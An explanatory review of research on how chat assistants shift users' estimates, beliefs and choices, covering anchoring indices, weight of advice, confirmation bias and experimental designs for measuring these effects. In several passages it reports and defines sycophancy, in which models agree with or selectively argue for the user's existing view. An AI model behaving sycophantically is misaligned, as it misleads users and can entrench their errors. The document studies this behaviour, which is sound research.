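# How chat assistants' answers shift users' beliefs and judgements, and how to measure it

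## What anchoring, advice-taking and confirmation bias mean when the source is a chat assistant

A chat assistant is a program that converses with users through a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to produce fitting replies. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, put ChatGPT, the best known of these programs, at 1 billion weekly users by 2026. People ask assistants for plain facts and for advice about investments, job searches, symptoms and legal trouble.

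Someone who consults a chat assistant may come away with a different estimate, opinion or choice, or may hold their original view more firmly. Psychologists studied such shifts long before language models existed, when the source was a printed number, another person or a newspaper article. Much of the research on chat assistants borrows three of their ideas: anchoring, advice-taking and confirmation bias. Research on language models has added a fourth, sycophancy, which describes the source's behaviour rather than the person's.

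### Anchoring

Anchoring happens when a number that a person has seen pulls their later estimate towards it. In a classic experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65 (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*). Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median (middle) estimate was 25 among people who saw 10, and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

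The anchoring index turns this into a single figure. It is the difference between the typical estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

So estimates were roughly a third of a point higher for each extra point on the wheel. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

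In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman had a separate calibration group estimate the same quantities, then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. The anchors were therefore low and high relative to what people guess anyway, which let the researchers pool results from very different questions. Where plausible answers run from thousands to billions, researchers can first take the logarithm of all four numbers in the index, as *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) does, so that the index compares ratios instead of differences.

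That paper applies the index to language models themselves, not to their effect on people, but a similar experiment helps illustrate the scale. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave anchors to an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B. On ordinary general-knowledge questions the median index was 0.000, because the model gave the answer it had learned. On questions about invented quantities the index ran from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. The paper's baseline for humans is about 0.49. People usually know something about the question and base their estimate only partly on the anchor.

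### Taking advice

Nobody in the wheel experiment states an opinion before the wheel spins, so the index can only compare groups. Research on advice-taking follows one person through a sequence instead. The person makes a first estimate, sees somebody else's answer, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person has covered:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

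Suppose a user guesses that two cities lie 400 km apart. The assistant gives 600 km, and the user settles on 450. The user has moved 50 km out of a possible 200, a weight of 0.25. Staying at 400 would give 0 and switching to 600 would give 1. (The ratio behaves badly when the advice lands very close to the first estimate.)

People tend to give their own first guess too much weight. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* describes this as an established finding and adds that estimates would be more accurate if people relied more on advice. The source of the advice does not always make much difference to how far people revise their estimates. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave an average weight of 0.38 to advice from a company's AI, 0.41 to a personal AI's and 0.44 to a human expert's.

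An average like that can hide two different habits, though. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured the weight that participants gave to a language model's answers and found that they mostly either took the model's answer or kept their own. Taking the model's answer was more common in several conditions, including the one with no added warnings. Half of the model's answers were deliberately wrong, and the participants' estimates did not significantly improve.

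Whether a high weight of advice is good or bad therefore depends on the quality of the advice. Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, while appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. A user in a hurry may accept an answer without trusting it much, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do with a wrong answer.

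### Confirmation bias

Unlike anchoring and advice-taking, which concern a number that comes from outside, confirmation bias concerns how people treat evidence when they already have a view. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes it as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence", which distinguishes it from a lawyer's deliberate building of a one-sided case. Nickerson also points out that people show the bias even on questions in which they have no stake. The term covers at least three kinds of behaviour, which a study of chat assistants has to distinguish.

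One form of confirmation bias is one-sided search. The standard illustration is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them by proposing other triplets, and the experimenter tells them whether each one fits. Someone who suspects "successive even numbers" will typically try triplets such as 8-10-12 and 20-22-24. If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", each of these gets a yes and the mistake goes unnoticed. Trying 3-5-7 would reveal it, because that triplet breaks the suspected rule but still gets a yes.

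The same thing happens with search engines. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite research in which people typed narrow queries such as "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would have returned results on both sides. With a chat assistant, the wording of the prompt plays the role of the search term. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) suggests that users may select what they are exposed to in this way without choosing a slanted source, and possibly without noticing.

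People can interpret evidence in favour of a theory they like, even when everyone sees the same evidence. Nickerson reports experiments in which children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether they liked the theory it related to. Some later remembered the evidence as fitting their theory better than it had.

In uneven weighting, a person understands both sides correctly but gives more weight to evidence that supports their view and tries to discredit or explain away the rest.

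A chat log can show one-sided search directly because it records the user's questions. It shows much less of the other two, which happen in the user's head. To study those, a researcher could give people with opposite views the same text and compare how they interpret it.

### Sycophancy in the model, reinforcement in the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or selectively support the person it is talking to. Researchers define it slightly differently. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image; the model moves towards it; and the answer becomes less honest or less sound as a result. Warmth by itself does not count, and neither does sincere agreement. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses a simpler test, counting an answer as sycophantic if it changed because the user stated a belief. Agreement is not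 sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer to a neutral question. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) singles out "factual" sycophancy, where a model endorses a claim that it would otherwise identify as false.

All of these definitions of sycophancy can be tested without human participants. A researcher sends the model two versions of a question, one with the user's opinion and one without, and compares the replies. Reinforcement, by contrast, is a change in a person, who moves further in the direction they already favoured or becomes surer of it. Finding sycophancy in a model is only a reason to look for reinforcement in its users and does not establish it.

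Testing whether a chat assistant shifts users' beliefs or judgements requires an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people either to discuss a topic with the assistant or to a control group, which shows what would have happened without that discussion. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including age, knowledge and stubbornness, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the conversation. The control group may have no chat at all or a placebo conversation, which is a chat of similar length on an unrelated topic.

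Researchers often report the resulting difference in standard deviation (SD) units. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing effects by it makes them comparable across different scales. If donations in a study have a standard deviation of £20, an effect of 0.2 SD is £4.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran such an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks, including investing, sharing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly determined whether they chatted with an assistant before deciding. The assistant was sycophantic, being 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together after chatting than without a chat. A version prompted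 to be more sycophantic brought them together less, so the sycophancy did do some harm. But someone who had read only the transcripts would probably have guessed the wrong direction for the overall effect.

The inference also fails in the other direction. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that when a high-quality adviser largely agrees with someone, the person's estimate barely moves but their confidence rises significantly. An honest assistant that happens to agree with its user could presumably have the same effect, reinforcing the user's belief without being sycophantic.

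Reinforcement can also happen when the user is unbiased. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a perfectly rational person can grow increasingly certain of a wrong idea if the assistant keeps supplying examples picked to fit that idea and the person takes them for a fair sample.

### Estimates, beliefs, attitudes, confidence and choices

An assistant can change a user's estimates, factual beliefs, attitudes, confidence or choices, and the effect may differ for each. Suppose someone asks an assistant about caffeine. Their guess at how many milligrams a cup of coffee contains is an estimate of a number that has a true value. Their view on whether caffeine raises blood pressure is a factual belief, which researchers can record as true or false or as a probability. Their view on whether schools should ban energy drinks is an attitude, which no fact settles. Their confidence is how sure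 they are of any of these answers, and the drink they order is a choice.

Studies of public opinion often measure attitudes. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), for example, randomly assigned people to four conditions that varied the bias of the information and the sycophancy of the AI, and measured their views on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates. Because there is no correct answer, a study like this can detect a change in attitude but can't show whether the change is an improvement or an error.

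A shift in one outcome is weak evidence for a shift in another. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. Those ratings alone would have suggested that the models were more persuasive, but when participants then decided how much money to give to charity, their donations did not differ from those of people who had talked to a human or to nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants' choices became more similar, their accuracy on tasks with a right answer rose by 0.12 SD, and they became more confident that they had chosen well. The rise in confidence would have looked worrying on its own, but the rise in accuracy suggests it was at least partly justified.

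### How an assistant differs from a wheel

The wheel of fortune was a good anchor because its number carried no information. As Collins points out, any effect it had on an estimate was therefore a mistake. An assistant's answer does carry information, and Collins objects to calling it a bias when people follow advice they have reason to think accurate. An anchoring index of 0.36 is evidence of error when the anchor came from a wheel, but it might reflect too little movement when the anchor came from an assistant that is usually right. One way to separate error from justified advice-taking is to show the same numbers under different labels. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* presents each anchor once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable source, then subtracts one anchoring index from the other. The paper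 tests language models, but researchers could use the same method with people.

An assistant also responds to the user's own words. Batista and Griffiths give the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether movies are getting longer "or is it just me", then asks the same question with "shorter". The chatbot is likely to affirm either one. Participants in a live chat therefore help produce the evidence they see, whereas in a classic experiment the researcher chooses it. A lopsided transcript may reflect a one-sided question, a sycophantic model, or both.

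In a typical advice-taking experiment, the advice is a bare number, but an assistant usually explains its answer in fluent, confident prose, sometimes with citations. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users can mistake this polish for reliability, and that an answer may be partly right, which makes responses to it hard to score simply as "accepted" or "rejected". A participant may also accept the argument but ignore the number.

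Finally, the advice can change from one conversation to the next. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports that when the model was asked directly to make the donation decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, but its suggestions varied in live conversations with participants. Testing the model only by direct query would have led to wrong predictions about the advice many participants received.

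## When following an assistant's answer is reasonable and when it is an error

Researchers have used "anchoring" for opposite behaviours. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured it by how often people agreed with an AI's prediction. *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022) treated a person's own first estimate as the anchor, so moving towards the AI counted as overcoming the bias. A user who guesses 400 km, hears 600 from an assistant and settles on 550 is strongly anchored by the first definition but has mostly overcome anchoring by the second.

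A researcher can judge whether it was reasonable for a user to follow an assistant's answer only by comparing how far the user moved with some view of how far they ought to have moved.

### The best weight on a number

Suppose a user and a model both estimate a quantity. Their errors are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The errors are also independent, so a high guess from the user tells us nothing about whether the model's is high too. If the user gives the model's answer a weight of w, then

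final error = (1 − w) × user's error + w × model's error

A common measure of inaccuracy is the average squared error. For unbiased estimates this is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Because the errors are independent, the variances simply add:

average squared error = (1 − w)² × user variance + w² × model variance

Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where the two changes balance, at (1 − w) × user variance = w × model variance, which gives

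best w = user variance / (user variance + model variance)

*Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews more than fifty years of work on the problem and traces this approach to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of forecasts.

If the user's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the model's have one of 10, the best weight to give the model's answer is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. The final errors then have a standard deviation of 8.9, lower than either source's alone. With a weight of 0.5, the standard deviation is 11.2, which is worse than copying the model. So a user with an observed weight of 0.5 is under-using the model here, even though they have moved a long way towards its answer.

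An average weight of 0.5 can also come from half the users copying the model and half ignoring it. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then 15.8 instead of 11.2.

To use the formula, a researcher has to estimate both error spreads, for instance by asking the model and people working without it questions with known answers. If the model's answers are 10 too high on average and the user doesn't know it, the squared bias is added to the model's variance, and the best weight on the model's answer falls to 400 / 600, or 0.67. The formula also treats a guess that is 10 too high as no worse than one that is 10 too low. That would be a poor assumption for a drug dose. *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights depend strongly on such asymmetries.

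### When the user and the model make the same mistakes

Independence is often unrealistic. The user and the model may both have picked up a figure from the same wrong web page. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, the best weight becomes

best w = (user variance − ρ × user SD × model SD) / (user variance + model variance − 2ρ × user SD × model SD)

With the same error spreads and a correlation of 0.5, that is (400 − 100) / (400 + 100 − 200) = 1. The user should adopt the model's answer outright. At this correlation the user's error behaves like the model's error with extra noise on top, so mixing in the user's estimate only adds noise. At higher correlations the best weight exceeds 1, and the user should in principle go past the model's answer. (If the user were the more accurate of the two, correlation would lower the best weight instead.)

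A chat assistant that has seen the user's guess can create this correlation itself. Go back to the case of independent errors, and suppose a sycophantic assistant shifts its answer a fifth of the way towards the user's figure. Its answer is now 80% model and 20% user, which is already the ideal mixture, and the user should accept it whole. A researcher who saw a weight of 1 might mistake that for blind copying. (What the agreement should do to the user's confidence is a separate calculation.)

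*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an image classifier's predictions. The classifier was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against the pooled opinion of five senior specialists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. In the paper's model, giving the predictions too little weight only loses some of their benefit, but ignoring the overlap can make radiologists perform worse than they would without the AI.

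### The rule for yes-or-no answers

When a user and an assistant give different answers to a yes-or-no question, the user can't move partway toward the assistant's answer and must either keep their own or switch. Switching is reasonable when, given the disagreement, the assistant is more likely to be right.

Suppose the user is right 60% of the time and the model 80%, with independent errors. Out of 100 questions, only the model is right on 32 (0.8 × 0.4) and only the user is right on 12 (0.6 × 0.2). They disagree on these 44, and the model is right on 73% of them. If the user has no other information about which answer is right, they should switch to the model's answer whenever the two disagree.

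That policy still means accepting 12 wrong answers. Each counts as over-reliance in the usual sense, although no better policy was available. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this way of counting leads to contradictory conclusions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to be following it too little. But when researchers sort the errors, they often find that accepted wrong answers cause most of the loss, which suggests that people follow it too much.

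Guo and colleagues solve this by looking only at disagreements and comparing how often people follow the AI with how often a rational person would, given the same information. They divide the lost accuracy into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. In the example, the model is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements. A user who switched in 32 of them, chosen at random, would be right in about 27 of the 44, while someone who always switched would be right in 32.

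Real users usually have more information to draw on. They may know their own town better than the model does, or notice that a cited source can't be found. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general tendency to accept or reject it. In its model, a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and it can help even someone who is poor at spotting errors.

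### The 85% that wasn't

Rastogi and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass a class. An AI (a simple statistical model) offered its own prediction. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and picked 15 practice examples on which it was that accurate. Its real accuracy on the test data was 66.5%. In the first experiment, with 47 participants, the researchers also changed eight of the 36 predictions from correct to incorrect, so only 58.3% of the predictions participants saw were correct.

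A second experiment, with 479 participants, used an AI that was right about 60% of the time. On questions where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone got 61.8% right, while groups that saw the AI's prediction got between 36% and 44%. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that anchoring on the AI had done harm.

Collins objects that the participants had good reason to trust the AI. They had heard that it was 85% accurate and then watched it perform at that level. The yes-or-no rule supports this objection. People working alone were right about 62% of the time. If errors are independent, someone at that level should expect an 85% accurate model to be right in about 78% of their disagreements, and a 60% accurate model in about 48%. So following the AI was clearly sensible given what participants knew, even though its true accuracy made doing so close to a coin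 toss.

Collins adds that participants could have avoided all harm from the AI's mistakes only by ignoring it, and they would then have lost its help when it was right. The harm and the help roughly cancelled out. The groups with AI answered 61.0% to 61.9% of all questions correctly, and people alone answered 61.9% correctly. The same objection applies to studies that plant errors in a chat assistant's answers if participants cannot know how often it errs.

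But a general accuracy figure is a reason to follow the AI only until the user has better information about the case at hand, and the participants had each student's details in front of them. The flipped predictions had originally been correct, so those details tended to count against the answer on the screen. Participants rejected 48% of the flipped predictions when they had 10 seconds per question and 67% when they had 25 seconds. The accuracy claim was the same in both cases, so at 10 seconds they were evidently missing cues they could use with more time.

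This reply works only if people get better at rejecting wrong answers specifically, because someone who rejects more answers of every kind will also catch more mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues report that disagreement with the unflipped predictions stayed near 10% at every time limit, which would support the reply. But Collins finds that figure implausibly low and suspects an error in the chart, and the effect of time only just reached statistical significance. The reply is sound in principle, but this experiment gives it fairly weak support.

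### Thinking costs time

Even a missed cue may be excusable, because looking for it takes effort. Resource-rational accounts of anchoring therefore judge people by how well they use limited time and attention. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman model estimation as a series of small adjustments away from a starting number. Each adjustment improves the estimate less than the one before but still takes time. At some point it makes sense to stop, usually while the estimate is still too close to the anchor.

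If this is right, people should adjust less when slowness is penalised and more when errors are. The same researchers tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Participants predicted when a bus passenger would depart, and could lose points for slowness, inaccuracy, both or neither. When there was no penalty for slowness, they covered 50.7% of the distance from their starting guess to the correct answer. When they lost points for each second they took, they covered 31.0%. Penalties for error had the opposite effect, raising the figure from 31.6% to 50.1%. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the starting number.

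Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users may accept a language model's output unchecked when checking would take more time and attention than they have. Many online experiments pay only a small bonus for accuracy, so light checking may be sensible. Researchers can test this by varying the stakes. If users check no more carefully when a mistake costs them £20 than when it costs 20p, lack of time is a less convincing justification for checking so little.

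### Do people usually follow AI too much or too little?

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

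The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 SD. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 SD short of the AI alone. One set of experiments in the sample shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

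In nearly all of these experiments, the person made the final decision. On the hotel reviews, accepting every AI answer would have scored 73%, so on balance people lost accuracy by overruling the AI. This fits Collins's view that the usual problem is moving too little towards the AI's answer. But this result doesn't show whether people overruled the AI too often or just in the wrong cases.

Most of the systems in that analysis were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI, with 1,955 effects from 420 papers as of October 2026. They found much the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 SD better than people alone, but 0.35 SD worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 effects because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the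 data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an exception to the average. People alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39% by itself, significantly improved people's results. The paper attributes good collaboration partly to users drawing information out of the model and checking it for errors. The best-weight formula leaves this out because it treats the assistant as the source of a single number. In a live chat, the user can ask for the reasoning, and a weak model may supply a useful step on the way to a wrong answer.

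### Choosing a standard

A random anchor gives the clearest grounds for calling movement towards it a bias, because it should get no weight. But participants have to believe that it is random. Lieder and his co-authors point out that even in the wheel experiment, people could reasonably assume that the researcher wouldn't ask whether the true figure was above or below the wheel's number if the answer were obvious. It is safer to tell participants plainly that the number is arbitrary. The result then applies to arbitrary numbers, and doesn't show that users are wrong to move towards an assistant's real answers.

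Comparing users' final answers with the truth, and with a control group's answers, shows whether the assistant made people more or less accurate, which is often what matters most in practice. It can't show that a particular user reasoned badly, because people who take advice sensibly will still sometimes be wrong. It also can't be used for ethical judgements and life choices, which, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, have no clear benchmark.

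Calibrated weighting compares the observed weight with the best one, or observed switching with the yes-or-no rule. This can show that people moved too far or not far enough, and how much accuracy they lost as a result. Whether they were unreasonable depends on what they could have known about the assistant. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) stresses that when people don't know how advice is produced, there is no single correct way to update on it without further assumptions. In its experiment, 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21, before and after an AI gave its opinion. Only about half the participants received details of the AI's training and accuracy. For the others, a researcher could say that a different response would have scored better, but would need to make assumptions about their beliefs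 to call their response irrational. A study of chat assistants can reduce the need for such assumptions by giving users a truthful accuracy figure, or practice questions with feedback.

The last standard, consistency across conditions, requires neither a random number nor a known truth. Researchers randomly vary a feature that should make no difference, such as whether the assistant presents the same answer and reasons in a plain or a polished layout. If users give the plain version an average weight of 0.4 and the polished one 0.7, at least one group is weighting the answer wrongly. The same test works for attitudes. A time limit would be a poor feature to vary, because people with less time have good reason to check less. The comparison also doesn't show which group, if either, gave the answer the right weight.

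## Designing the exposure: random anchors, scripted answers and live conversations

Once researchers have a standard for judging users' responses, they have to decide what participants will see. In the wheel experiment, everyone in a group saw the same meaningless number and could not change it. A chat assistant's answers vary between participants, carry information and depend on what each participant types, unless the researcher prevents this.

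| Feature of the classic experiment | What changes with a chat assistant | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The anchor carries no information | The assistant's number usually does, so moving towards it may be sensible | Show some people the same number as a random draw, or add a random shift to the assistant's real answer |
| Everyone in a group sees the same stimulus | The assistant words every reply differently | Script the reply, or let the wording vary and check that the groups differ only as intended |
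| The researcher chooses the evidence | The evidence depends on what the user types | Randomise the assistant's instructions and compare people by instruction, not by what their transcripts contain |
| The control group skips the stimulus | A chat also takes time and effort, and some people quit | Give the control group a placebo conversation of similar length |
| People give a first estimate before the advice | Stating an estimate may commit them to it | Ask a random half only, or at least ask every group |
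| Only the participant answers the question | The assistant may know the answer, or recognise the experiment | Try every item on the exact model beforehand |

### Scripted, shifted and live answers

Scripted answers give the researcher the most control. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants made eight decisions with AI advice. In the control condition, the advice switched to the alternative option on two randomly selected decisions. Because the selection was random, a different reaction to the switched advice can't be due to those decisions being harder. The drawback of scripted answers is that participants can't ask "are you sure?" when they normally would.

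Researchers can adapt a script from existing AI text. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took Amazon's AI-generated summaries of customer reviews and reversed their slant while keeping the sentence structure, so that a camera's "fast" autofocus became "slow". For each of four products, the 278 participants read the product description, then either the summary followed by the customer reviews or the reviews followed by the summary. They rated the product after each step. The summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. An experiment that combines an assistant's answer with other evidence should therefore randomise the order.

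For numerical questions, researchers can add a random shift to the assistant's real answer and measure how users' final estimates change. Suppose the assistant's real answer for the distance between two cities is 600 km, and the software changes it to 540 km for a random half of users and 660 km for the rest. If their final estimates average 500 km and 560 km respectively, a 120 km difference in the answer has produced a 60 km difference in the estimates. This difference can be attributed to the shift because chance decided who saw which figure. Comparing unshifted answers with final estimates across many questions would be misleading, because both tend to be higher when the true figure is higher, so they would rise and fall together even if users ignored the assistant.

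The shifted number has to fit the text around it. If the assistant writes that a drive takes six hours at 100 km/h, a distance of 660 km will look like a mistake. In a live chat, the user can also ask the assistant to check its calculation, and it may then give the original number. Random shifts therefore work best in single replies.

With a live model, researchers can randomise the instructions instead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) randomly assigned the position that a persuader, either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, had to argue for. Human persuaders argued against their own initial answer in 48% of trials, so their arguments did not simply reflect their beliefs.

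Assignment to a human or a model persuader was less random. Participants who found no human partner within three minutes moved to the model condition, where they made up 66 of the 141 people. They had waited longer and had arrived when fewer others were online, so they may have differed from the rest. Researchers could avoid this by waiting until two people are available before randomising.

A live experiment of this kind measures the effect of the instructions, including everything the assistant and the user did as a result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any particular argument. If users who received statistics changed their minds more often, the statistics may have persuaded them, or people who were already wavering may have asked for statistics.

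In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 try to move people away from their existing views, either in one message or in a six-turn conversation. They ran experiments on immigration (1,862 people) and school education (1,819 people). Most of the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the controls, and conversation had no clear advantage. A single message may therefore be an adequate substitute for a live conversation in studies of short attempts at persuasion. The results are weaker evidence about estimation tasks, where a user's follow-up question might expose a wrong number.

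Even the single messages aimed at persuasion varied in wording, because GPT-4 wrote a new one for each person. Argyle and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one text. To check what had varied, they plotted the texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The full texts clustered by type of treatment, as intended, but one-sentence summaries of their arguments overlapped, so the treatments differed mainly in presentation rather than argument.

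### Choosing the control group

Someone who discusses immigration with an assistant reads arguments and also spends several minutes typing. If researchers compare them with someone who went straight to the final question, they will attribute the effects of both to the arguments. Giving the comparison group a placebo conversation removes the difference in time and effort. Giving it a static text with the same facts tests whether conversation adds anything to the information.

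Argyle and colleagues used two controls, a six-turn chat about board games and a short fixed text on the same subject. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcomes, so the researchers pooled them. Chatting with a model apparently had little effect by itself on the political attitudes measured. It could still affect outcomes that depend on patience or concentration, such as accuracy on a long series of estimates.

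A control group with no chat is still useful for measuring the practical effect of giving people access to an assistant when they would otherwise have had nothing. The researcher then has to decide whether "nothing" is realistic, since many people would have used a search engine.

People also change their answers just because they get a second chance. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes a control for this. Participants answered ten yes-or-no reasoning questions and stated their confidence. Some then saw a model's answers, with or without the model's confidence, before revising their own. The control group could also revise, but saw only its own earlier answers. If 5% of answers change in such a control group and 20% change after people see the model's answers, the model accounts for about 15 percentage points of the change.

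Researchers must also decide whether advice appears automatically or participants have to request it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* uses both designs in its forecasting game. In one part, recommendations appeared on the screen. In another, participants had to enter a code within a time limit to get advice from the personal AI. The first design measures how people respond to advice once they have it, and the second measures whether they seek it. When advice is optional, the safe comparison is between everyone who had the option and everyone who did not. Comparing people who consulted the AI with people who didn't is risky because they chose their own groups.

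### Asking for a first judgement

Calculating the weight of advice requires a first estimate, but asking for one can change how people use the advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that people used others' opinions more accurately when they suspended their own judgement. *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it. Their estimates were less often close to the advice than those of people who had judged first.

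These results seem to conflict, so a researcher can't correct for the first question by assuming that it always makes people more stubborn.

Survey experiments on political attitudes give a better idea of how much asking the outcome question beforehand changes the measured effect. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found that measuring the outcome beforehand as well as afterwards did not significantly change treatment effects. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this again with 13,163 people, running six experiments in each of three samples. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the effect was smaller when people had answered the question beforehand.

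In one of these experiments, people learned that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised support for aid in one sample by 0.111 when people weren't asked a question first and by 0.068 when they were. In another sample the difference was much smaller, with increases of 0.063 without the question and 0.056 with it. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking beforehand in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the loss. But their experiments used short texts and changes in wording, and someone who has typed an estimate and then debated it with an assistant may feel more committed to it.

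At a minimum, a study should treat all groups alike except for the exposure being tested. In the charity experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants who received advice first stated a non-binding preference, while the control group made its final decision directly. The comparison therefore combined the effect of advice with any effect of having already named an amount. The groups donated similar amounts, but this may be because the two effects cancelled out.

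A better design asks a random half of each group for a first answer. If the assistant has the same effect in both halves, the question probably did no harm. Himmelstein, in *Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief*, goes further and treats the first beliefs as missing data, which a statistical model fills in. This lets researchers estimate belief change without asking everyone twice, although the result depends on how well the model predicts the missing answers. (Studies of whether an assistant reinforces an initial leaning have to record that leaning somehow.)

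### An outside anchor and a live assistant

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that applies behavioural science to policy, tested how a live assistant affects people's response to an anchor from another source. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), BIT recruited 3,793 adults in the UK and US in August 2025. Participants first said whether the number of babies born each day in the US was above or below a given figure. Half saw 100 and half saw 50,000, with a note that the figure was random. They then estimated the number themselves. The correct answer is about 9,900.

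BIT randomly assigned participants to four groups with different access to "Pip", an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first group had no assistant, the second could click to consult Pip, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but its version of Pip asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

Without the assistant, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher after the high anchor than after the low one. When people had to use the ordinary assistant, the gap was about 2,000. The anchors were 49,900 apart, so the anchoring index fell from 24,000 / 49,900 ≈ 0.48 to 2,000 / 49,900 ≈ 0.04. BIT's regression, which adjusts for age, income and other characteristics, gives slightly different figures, shown here for all four groups.

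| Access to the assistant | Adjusted gap between medians | Index | Completed the study | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23,603 | 0.47 | 94% | 5 min 59 s |
| Optional | 9,584 | 0.19 | 83% | 7 min 20 s |
| Required | 839 | 0.02 | 70% | 9 min 49 s |
| Required, reflective | 19,640 | 0.39 | 65% | 9 min 48 s |

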